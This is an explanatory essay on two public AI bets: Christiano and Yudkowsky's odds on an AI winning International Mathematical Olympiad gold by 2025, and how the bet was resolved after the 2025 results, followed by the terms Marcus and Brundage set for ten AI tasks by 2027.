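# Two public bets about AI and how they were made resolvable: Christiano–Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold, Marcus–Brundage on ten tasks

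## How Christiano and Yudkowsky turned a disagreement into odds on Olympiad gold

Operationalization means turning a vague claim into a question people can check by a stated date. AI forecasters especially need it. The seemingly opposite claims "AI will change the world gradually" and "AI will change the world all at once" are both so loose that a believer in either could look back on almost any decade and feel vindicated. To get a verdict, the two sides have to agree beforehand on resolution criteria, the written conditions for deciding who is right. Someone can then resolve the question, or declare its outcome.

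Two pairs of people have done this in public. In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky put odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for decades. They staked no money, only their standing as forecasters. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The Olympiad bet grew out of a much larger quarrel that had little to do with mathematics.

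### Two views of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest to very great effects on the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, as Scott Alexander explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), so Christiano was forecasting a period of unusually fast growth before an even faster one. He reasoned that whoever can build a remarkable machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, which would still have been worth a lot. Alexander reported that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

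Yudkowsky typed out his reactions to the essay in September 2021, and he and Christiano published the transcript that November. In it, he said his main expectation was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds." He accepted that weaker precursors would exist, but denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He noted that an almost critical nuclear pile had existed about an hour before the first critical one. He also expected regulators to keep useful but imperfect AI out of most of the economy, so economic statistics would give little warning.

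Christiano's claim about doublings is precise enough to judge, but it makes a poor bet because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be alive to pay him.

### The hunt for something to bet on

Christiano offered to bet on nearly anything and asked Yudkowsky to pick, but a bet was hard to find because each man thought his view described the present-day world. In another transcript from the same series, they discussed this problem with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. She suggested taking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky expected that he would point to a trend, such as how quickly AI passes from human-level to superhuman skill at a task, and Christiano would adopt it as his own forecast, leaving them nothing to bet on. Alexander's summary was that Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected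 steady growth until everyone suddenly died, so their forecasts would look identical until then.

Yudkowsky also listed events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he himself was. In a comment under Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he named ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in any four-year period before the world ends, and $10 trillion spent on training a single AI model. None of these led to a bet. Christiano did not expect many $10 million programmers either, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after humanity had faced the risk from misaligned AI. On growth, he was willing to offer 25% on four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. But he acknowledged that Yudkowsky could collect only once the end of the world looked too close for four such years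 to happen first.

Automated theorem proving came up almost in passing, when Yudkowsky said in the comments on the first transcript that he might be more bullish about it than Christiano, if only as a source of impressive but unprofitable demonstrations. He asked what Christiano thought it would be unable to do within five years. Christiano replied that IMO gold was significantly more than five years away. His median guess, made with almost no thought, was that in five years automated solvers would be able to solve 10% of IMO shortlist problems, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities. Yudkowsky said he would "not be surprised at all" by startling headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, which gave them a specific number to disagree about after weeks of discussion.

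The disagreement was odd because both men expected the answer to be No. A reader suggested finding a lesser achievement that Yudkowsky thought well over 50% likely and Christiano thought unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that it would be very hard to find anything within five years to which he gave a 75% chance and Christiano 25%. He rarely reached 75% on anything except obvious certainties, because he thought the future was not that easy to predict. His theory of AI implied that there would be surprises but not which ones, and bets against such a theory tend to be about small probabilities.

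### The contest and the Grand Challenge

The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Each problem requires a full proof and is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. According to the IMO, organizers plan for difficulty to rise in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so problems 3 and 6 should be the hardest.

The score needed for a gold medal isn't fixed in advance, so anyone betting on a future gold doesn't know what the cutoff will be. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), medals normally go to at most half of the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, or roughly one gold for every twelve contestants. The Jury, made up of the national team leaders, sets the boundaries after the marking. According to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), its members have voted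 since 2015 using charts of how many medals each option would give, without seeing the scores behind them. The gold cutoff was 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could draw on conditions already set for the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal by Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and others to build an AI that wins gold. The AI would receive each problem in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and would have to produce a formal proof that Lean could verify within ten minutes. It would have the same four and a half hours per set of three problems as a human, with unlimited computing power but no internet access and no partial credit. Its makers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the contest. Winning gold under these rules looked remote in 2020. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said in Quanta Magazine's *At the Math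 Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* that an entry that year would "probably get a zero."

Because the marking is all-or-nothing, an AI can score only multiples of seven under these rules. Four solved problems give 28 points and five give 35, so four are enough for gold when the cutoff is 28 or less. In 2024 the cutoff was above 28, and an entrant would have needed five.

The bet took its conditions from rules that the organizers had labelled a preliminary proposal and never finished. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been on the team, called the challenge basically inactive and said that Selsam had lost interest after deciding that informal, ordinary-language mathematics was the way forward.

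Yudkowsky immediately objected to the open-source condition, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast false even if the technology existed. A company might build a gold-winning system and keep it private, and he did not want to predict what companies would publish. He restated his claim as a probability above 16% of the "technical capability existing by end of 2025," which someone might measure, for example, on past IMO problems that the AI had not seen in training. Christiano did not care about open source either, and said he was not very worried about whether the two of them could tell if a system had merely memorized its answers.

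### The odds

Yudkowsky got his 16% by doubling a figure from the forecasting site Metaculus, where, a commenter told him, forecasters gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Christiano began at 1% for 2024, moved to perhaps 2%, and then gave a figure below 4% for the end of 2025. He then went through ten years of past papers, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. Gold looked possible to him in 2011 and 2015, tough but possible in four other years, and unlikely in the remaining four. He had underestimated how often four solved problems were enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8%, since an AI with several attempts might get a lucky year.

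In February 2022, after OpenAI had announced a system that proved some olympiad problems, Christiano wrote up the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and gave both sides a last chance to adjust. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky above 16%, that an AI built before one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at that contest, under the time limits and similar rules of the Grand Challenge. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to give a higher probability, which would earn him more credit if he won. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano later said he would treat the figure as exactly 16%.

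The post gave two inconsistent deadlines. Yudkowsky's wording referred to technical capability by the end of 2025, while Christiano's referred to an AI that existed before the contest. A system finished in November 2025 that could solve that July's contest problems would satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. The phrase "time controls etc." also left unclear which other Grand Challenge rules applied. Christiano didn't clarify the terms until 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that both companies announced gold-level results that year.

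Other people were more optimistic than either man. A reader opened a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, where traders buy contracts that pay out if the event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. It traded at 58% early on, before one bettor pushed it down to 40%. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, as he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

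### Keeping score

The prize was "epistemic credit," measured in bits. One bit is a doubling of the weight that an observer gives to one forecaster relative to the other. The rule behind it is Bayes' theorem: multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability he gave to what actually happened. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI does, Christiano gains

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit.

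An observer who initially trusts the two equally would put the chance of gold at 12%, the average of their estimates. A gold medal would lead her to give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight, while four years without one would raise Christiano's share only to about 52%. Failure would shift the weights less because both men expected it, Christiano only slightly more than Yudkowsky.

This also means that the bet was never likely to give much evidence about who was right. Even if one of them had exactly the right probability, he could expect to gain only four or five hundredths of a bit. Christiano knew that one such bet was weak evidence and wanted to make more. In November he had calculated that eight bets at 4% against 12% would double his relative weight if he won them all, but he and Yudkowsky found only one.

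A commenter thought that even the one bit, which meant doubling Yudkowsky's weight, was "far too strong" because neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter would multiply the weight by something like 1.05, and would also want to look at details that a yes-or-no question leaves out, such as whether the gold came in 2022 or 2025. Christiano largely agreed. He said the arithmetic was right for a formal mixture of forecasters, but the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while people wanted to compare the two men's models of AI. Observers also had other evidence about them, and it was not independent of the bet. Christiano moved the passage about doubling into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

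That concession seems correct, but it weakens the exercise less than one might think, because Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his own beliefs. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, since a win would suggest that engineering effort and who happens to try what matter more than gradual scaling. He would also take it as some support for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. In odds, the change on transformative AI is exactly a doubling and the one on hard takeoff is a little more, which is about as much as the formula moved the weights.

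Christiano also said that the question mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It was weak evidence about deep facts of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. There was hardly any trend, so it could not test trend extrapolation. It also did little to test his case for gradual progress, which concerned crowded and profitable fields, and few people had invested in theorem proving. A silver or bronze medal, which he put at maybe 20%, would not change his views, and Yudkowsky would get no credit for one unless he staked a prediction on it too.

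### The hardest problem

Christiano had wanted to bet on the hardest IMO problems, because he felt surest that machines would fail on those, especially the ad hoc ones with no standard method of solution. Solving such problems goes together with winning gold among human contestants, but the connection is weaker for a machine, which might get its points from easy problems in a lucky year. So he separately gave a 4% chance that an AI built before one of the four contests could solve that contest's hardest problem.

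Resolving the bet required identifying the hardest problem. Christiano would have preferred to choose it after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure in advance. He chose problem 6 by default. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

Commenters criticized this from both sides. One pointed out that the people who set the IMO have no reason to care whether a problem is hard for machines. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that could be proved in one line once somebody had written the right routine. The same commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold. Christiano granted much of this. He estimated perhaps a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the hardest problem in one of four years,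 and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That alone gives 5%, more than his stated 4%. He said that if he lost that way, readers could fairly mark him down, though he would consider it a bit of a technicality.

A former jury member of another olympiad argued the opposite, that gold should be much more likely than solving the hardest problem and that a ratio of two to one was far too small. He thought programs could already work through most geometry problems mechanically, and the five easiest problems in 2015 were all of kinds that might suit a machine. A specialized system could have scored 35 that year with no chance of solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. Christiano found this plausible too.

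Google DeepMind entered two systems in the 2024 contest: AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* recounts, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4. Their four full solutions were worth 28 points, a silver-medal score, and Christiano's terms gave no credit for silver. The gold boundary was 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024), and a British student who also scored 28 took silver.

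Even with one more point, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 would not have earned gold under the time limits. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof took up to three days on others, far over the limit of four and a half hours for a set of three. People had also translated the problems into formal language by hand. The Grand Challenge rules allowed this, since they had the AI start from a Lean version, although it would be a serious departure from the students' contest.

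Problem 6 that year concerned functions on the rational numbers, which is algebra. Problem 3 concerned a sequence in which, from some point on, each term counts how often the previous term has already appeared, which is combinatorics. Both parts of Christiano's exception applied, so his "hardest problem" was number 3, which AlphaProof had not solved. If he had written only "problem 6," only the time limit would have kept him from losing.

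The British team's scores suggest that this was foresight rather than a convenient loophole. None of its six members fully solved problem 6, which AlphaProof solved, while four solved problem 5, a combinatorics problem that AlphaProof did not solve. Difficulty for these students and difficulty for AlphaProof differed in the direction that Christiano guessed when he ranked combinatorics above algebra. The commenters also had a point, since Epoch AI described AlphaProof's way of solving problem 6 as "surprisingly uninteresting." The 4% claim also survived the summer of 2025, when the experimental models did not solve that year's hardest problem, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*.

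## Whether the 2025 results of OpenAI and Google DeepMind counted

Before the July 2025 contest, Christiano made the terms of the bet more precise in a long comment on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. He posted it on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which a reader had opened and which then stood at 45%. He said he would concede if someone credibly announced that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for a gold medal.

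### What Christiano would accept

By "built," he meant that the company had written the software, had the computers in place and had chosen which version and settings to run. The company could not adjust anything after seeing the problems. The AI had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems, and partial solutions earned nothing. It could answer in a formal language or in ordinary prose, but a prose entry had to end with a single proof for marking.

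Under the rule on repeated attempts, an AI could write many candidate proofs and choose one to submit, but a company could not run a hundred full attempts and report whichever one got gold. The company could divide its computers among a hundred approaches within one attempt if an automatic rule picked the answer. Christiano would also concede if a hundred companies each made an attempt on their own computers and any of them succeeded.

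He also decided in advance what to assume when a company left something out. Suppose a company reported that its AI had solved problem 4 almost instantly and problem 5 in three hours, but gave no time for problem 6, which the AI missed. Christiano would assume that the AI had split its time evenly between problems 5 and 6, with 2.25 hours for each, and would give no credit for problem 5. If a company would not say how long its AI had taken, and the design seemed to benefit from enormous amounts of computing, he would assume that it had exceeded the time limit. But if the attempt came within a week of the contest and nothing clearly suggested tampering, he would trust that nobody had adjusted the system.

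Christiano expected companies to mark their own proofs. He would accept any defensible result and did not want to quibble over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. In a really doubtful case, he would estimate the AI's chance of full marks if it had an effective team leader to argue for it, as students do. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who has worked as an IMO coordinator, compares the leaders to defense attorneys and the coordinators, who mark the scripts, to prosecutors, but says the process is much friendlier in practice.

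### July or December

Christiano thought the biggest confusion was between "before the 2025 IMO" and "end of 2025." Yudkowsky had used the later date, and so had Christiano early in their conversation. Christiano said that his 8% applied to an AI built before the contest, and that Yudkowsky had never corrected this. He would have given about 10% if the AI could attempt the 2025 problems any time through the end of the year. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on such a late attempt, Christiano wouldn't love it but wouldn't call it crazy, since the two would have predicted different events.

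Traders had already argued over a more generous reading. After OpenAI released its o1 and o3-mini reasoning models, one trader proposed testing them on the 2024 problems. He argued that the original dialogue covered every contest from 2022 to 2025, and that the end-of-2025 deadline implied that a newer model could be tested on an older contest if it hadn't been trained on the questions. Eric Neyman, another trader, replied that a model built after the 2024 contest plainly wasn't "built before the IMO." A third pointed out that such a model's training data might include the answers.

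The market would resolve Yes if either bettor acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader worried that Yudkowsky or Christiano might admit losing the bet as worded but claim to have been right in spirit, which would leave everyone else stuck. Christiano replied in the thread that he agreed with Neyman. He would judge only on the 2025 IMO, and he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

Reading the bet as requiring a new exam was better, because testing on old papers would have required outsiders to establish what was in a company's training data. A new exam largely removes that problem. The choice of deadline made no difference because the results came in July.

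### The two results

OpenAI announced on Saturday 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. On Monday 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had solved the same five problems and received the same score.

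Both models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models, found DeepMind's result much more impressive than its 2024 silver-medal score because a single model had worked within the time limit and nobody had to translate the problems first.

DeepMind submitted its proofs to IMO coordinators for marking, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. According to OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company instead had three former IMO medalists mark each proof independently and settled the scores once they agreed unanimously.

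| Christiano's condition | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Enough full solutions for gold | Five, marked by IMO coordinators | Five, marked by three medalists of OpenAI's choosing |
| 4.5 hours a day | The company's word | The company's word |
| System fixed before the problems appeared | The company's word, with the benefit of the doubt for a result within a week | The same |
| No picking among whole attempts | The company's word | The company's word |

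So the official marking of DeepMind's proofs settled only the first condition. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods," including how much computing the companies used and whether any human had been involved.

OpenAI's marking was open to more doubt because its five solved problems put the model exactly at the gold cutoff of 35, and losing a single point would have meant silver. Christiano had dismissed the difference between six points and seven, but in 2025 it decided the medal. A commenter under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* suspected that fairer judges might have deducted enough to put the model just below the cutoff. In late June, before the contest, Joseph Myers had explained in the Lean community's chat that marks comparable with the students' require the mark schemes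 that coordinators use, which the IMO does not publish. He thought that developers who wanted a proper assessment should already have been asking the organizers for one.

OpenAI's proofs were also hard to read because they were written in clipped half-sentences. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that markers get through a clean, standard proof quickly but have to check a messy one step by step to decide whether it holds. However, both companies published their proofs, so anyone could look for mistakes, and Epoch AI credited both models with solving the five problems without logical gaps.

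The same coordinator asked whether the companies had released their exact prompts, since a small hint can make a problem much easier. He said he would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere. DeepMind disclosed that it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general tips on approaching IMO questions. Students arrive with far more preparation than that, and Christiano had not forbidden it. He had ruled out help with a particular problem only for formal entries, where the person translating the question might give something away.

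### Why the bet went to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's case does not depend on OpenAI's result, because Christiano had agreed to concede if any one company succeeded, and DeepMind's proofs had official marks. There was only DeepMind's word on time, tampering and selection, but Christiano had said before the contest that he would trust a company on such matters if it reported its result promptly. A third company, Harmonic, also solved the five easier problems, with formal proofs.

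The first reaction under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* was more cautious. After OpenAI's announcement but before DeepMind's, a commenter thought the result did not yet meet the standards of the bet but looked "pretty close" to a win for Yudkowsky. The market had jumped to 93%. Another commenter thought OpenAI had already met Yudkowsky's own wording about technical capability. A later commenter reported that the market resolved Yes "with Paul confirming." One copy of the market's page dates the resolution to 9 December. The rules required an acknowledgment from only one of the two, so Christiano's was enough, and it is more convincing than Yudkowsky's would have been because Christiano lost.

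This was the right outcome under the terms Christiano had written. Rejecting it requires assuming that DeepMind lied about the time limit or secretly ran the exam many times, and nobody produced evidence of either.

### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medalist, raised a different objection, that results depend on the conditions of the test. He asked people to imagine a team of six students whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give them several days per problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or let them use computer algebra and textbooks. The students might work together, or the leader might nudge them toward promising ideas and then submit only the best of their six answers. If nobody did well, the team might withdraw without anyone hearing that it had taken part. Students who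 might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could win gold under some of these. Tao therefore declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose makers had not disclosed their method before the contest, and he stressed that he did not have a single company in mind.

This is a strong objection to saying that an AI is "as good as" a gold medalist, or that one company's model is better than another's, but a weak objection to the bet's resolution, because Christiano had considered several of the same changes and allowed some of them. He forbade extra days but let many copies of a model work in parallel and choose their best answer, which is roughly Tao's example of a team of six whose leader picks the answer. He also allowed other companies to withdraw quietly, since only one had to succeed. His terms, like those of the Grand Challenge, limited hours but not computing power,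 so a company could fit a vast amount of work into 4.5 hours. Tao compared this to the leader putting the students in a machine where months pass during the exam.

Tao wanted a controlled comparison, while Christiano and Yudkowsky had asked whether an AI could win Olympiad gold at all.

### Five easier problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI accepted the medal results but argued that they showed little. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who scores olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy by IMO standards and 50 is "brutal." He rated the six 2025 problems as follows:

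| Problem | Subject | Rating | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single very hard one, rated 50, and five rated 25 or below. Since 2000, only one other contest had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems were rated 50. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The new models therefore faced five problems no harder than what AI could already do and one harder than anything it had done, so their score is consistent with any level of ability between the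 two.

Epoch AI also read the proofs. Problem 1 asks about lines that cover a triangle of points, and a person can solve it by seeing that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, which reduces every larger case to a small one. Chen's solution makes that reduction in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Problem 3, the hardest they solved, can be solved by plugging in the obvious values, starting with prime numbers. The models impressed Epoch AI with their reliability. Each had one submission per problem, and no computer could check a prose proof, yet all five proofs held up.

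Later work supports the view that the ability was already there. Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a procedure in which a model writes a proof, checks it and repairs it. They used it to get gold-level results on the 2025 problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, none of which was a secret experimental system. Christiano could not have counted the GPT-5 result, because OpenAI had not released it by the time of the contest.

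The uneven difficulty of the 2025 paper probably helped the models win their medals. In a more typical year, with two hard problems, they might have solved only four, which is not always enough for gold. Christiano's 8% forecast had included the possibility of such a lucky year.

But Epoch AI was comparing July 2025 with the spring of 2025, while the bet's baseline was February 2022. The results were surprising compared with what was expected in 2022, though much of the unexpected progress came before the medals. Christiano wrote before the contest that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

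Another doubt was whether the results mattered for mathematical research. In July 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that only time would tell. They noted that many top mathematicians did well in such contests when young, but many others did not, and that the skills involved are far from the most important ones in original research. Marcus also observed that OpenAI's model had scored only slightly higher than DeepMind's 2024 systems. People were excited because they assumed it was much more general, but OpenAI had not yet given direct evidence of that. This is a fair criticism of the excitement, but it does not affect the bet, since neither bettor had required a general system or said anything about research.

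### The problem nobody solved

Christiano's other forecast did better. Problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so neither of his exceptions applied and problem 6 was the "hardest problem" by his rule. OpenAI's model produced no solution to it, and one of the company's researchers said the model "knew" it didn't have one. According to Epoch AI, no language model even found the right final answer, which is well below the naive guess of 4048.

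Christiano had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, ad hoc combinatorics, but he earned no credit for this because Yudkowsky had never given a probability for that question. Christiano was also wrong about how an AI would win gold. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would narrowly win a medal in a year when 28 points were enough. Instead, two language models each wrote five complete proofs in prose.

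### The quarrel over the announcement

Much of the anger that July was about OpenAI's timing. The Express Tribune reported that IMO judges certified the results of cooperating companies, including Google, and asked those companies to publish on 28 July. OpenAI was not part of this arrangement and announced its result before the students' closing party. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said pointedly that DeepMind had waited out of respect for the IMO Board's request and had since received permission to publish. One coordinator reportedly said that the jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate."

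Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it only to hold its announcement until after the closing ceremony, and that it had done so. Some critics said OpenAI had announced before the ceremony, but others who disapproved of the timing accepted that the announcement came afterward. Brown added that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and he said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language option.

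Even if OpenAI behaved badly, its five proofs could still be correct. The dispute over its conduct matters to the bet only because OpenAI stayed outside the IMO's arrangement, so the IMO did not mark its proofs. Christiano, however, had not required official marks.

### Other contracts on the same event

Polymarket's real-money market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* had 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Yes bets would pay out if any AI got an IMO gold medal by the end of 2025. The two named sources for the outcome were the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad (AIMO), a separate prize. In late trades, Yes sold for 0.1 cents and No for 99.9, so traders were practically certain of a No, although the Manifold market had counted the same event as a Yes.

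The choice of sources explains the gap. The Grand Challenge was inactive, and its rules required the winner to release its code before the contest. OpenAI had no plans to release anything with that level of ability for several months, and DeepMind was starting with a small group of trusted testers. A trader who correctly predicted that an AI would score 35 could therefore lose nearly all the money they had staked. Traders ran the same risk in a smaller Kalshi contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, which had $88,019 in volume, because Kalshi relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO prize.

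A second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, had terms closer to Christiano's. It required a gold-level score on the 2025 problems under human time limits, with formal or informal proofs, reported by reliable publications within a month after the contest. The July results met those terms. On Polymarket, the open-source condition seems to have caused the problem Yudkowsky had predicted.

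### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, had scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO in Shanghai. Huawei's Celia system also got full marks, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that it allowed no human intervention and sent its solutions to the organizers for grading. Seven of the 666 students got full marks. The investor Deedy Das then gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported that each scored 42.

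Christiano's 4% forecast held for the four contests it covered but would have failed at the next one, because a perfect score there included the hardest problem, however that problem is chosen. RedNote promised to make dots-note-3.0 open source "in the near future," which was already too late for the Grand Challenge.

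## The terms of the Marcus–Brundage bet and the objections to them

Christiano and Yudkowsky could borrow an existing exam. Marcus and Brundage disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth and adaptability of a human mind, and nobody holds a yearly exam in that. So they wrote their own list of ten tasks and published it on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

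Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, he wrote on leaving that neither any leading AI company nor the world was ready for AGI. He expected very rapid progress by default and thought there should be "brakes."

Marcus thought that developers were getting diminishing returns from building larger language models and had not stopped the models from making things up or reasoning badly. The day after the bet, in *Review of past predictions*, he forecast that 2025 would not bring AGI and that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, though he wouldn't have been shocked if none were solved. He also worried about rapid progress if work on aligning AI with human values did not keep up, so he and Brundage agreed more about the dangers than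 about the timing.

### From two challenges to Elon Musk

The tasks began as challenges to Elon Musk, who said in May 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus replied with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, and offered to bet $100,000. He thought the term AGI was too vague to bet on, so he proposed five tasks, adapted from something he and Ernest Davis had just written for someone working with Metaculus. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code or turn published mathematical proofs into formal ones. Musk would win if AI managed three of the five.

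The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts joined. The pool reached $500,000 within days, according to Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk did not respond.

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered him $1 million, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus recounted in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk ignored this too. Marcus then published a longer list in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, with eleven things that ordinary people do and three that some of the most skilled people do "at least occasionally."

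Marcus and Brundage arrived at the ten tasks by removing the physical work from the two lists. They dropped cooking, driving, mountain biking, cleaning, babysitting and caring for the elderly because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. A reader had told Marcus in 2022 that AGI might well arrive before any robot dexterous enough to cook.

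| Tier | Task, in short | Marcus's list |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | 2022 and 2024 |
| | 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | 2022 |
| | 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | 2024 |
| | 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | 2024 |
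| Experts | 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 |
| | 6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | 2022 |
| The most proficient humans | 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction | 2024 |
| | 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | 2024 |
| | 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | 2024 |
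| | 10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into formal proofs | 2022 |

AI must do tasks 7, 8 and 9 with little or no human involvement.

Those three tasks had a different purpose in April 2024. Musk had claimed that AI would outdo every human, and to refute it Marcus needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not. A prize-winning novel was a fair example. In the bet with Brundage, the same tasks became part of a test of generality, and Brundage cannot win unless AI completes at least one of them.

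### Eight of ten

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks, and Marcus wins if it fails any three. Six of the tasks lie below the top tier. If AI can do all six, Brundage still needs two of the top four. If it fails one of the six he needs three, and if it fails two he needs all four. He can't win without a prize-caliber book, screenplay or discovery, because the six lower tasks and formal proofs make only seven.

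If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of his. Suppose Brundage thinks his chance of winning is p. Taken at face value, the bet is worth making only if

2,000 × p > 20,000 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 20/22, or about 91%. Marcus needs to give himself only a little more than 2/22, or 9%. His acceptance is therefore compatible with anything from serious doubt to near certainty that he will win. Marcus and Brundage later added a note to the announcement explaining that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence and warning readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

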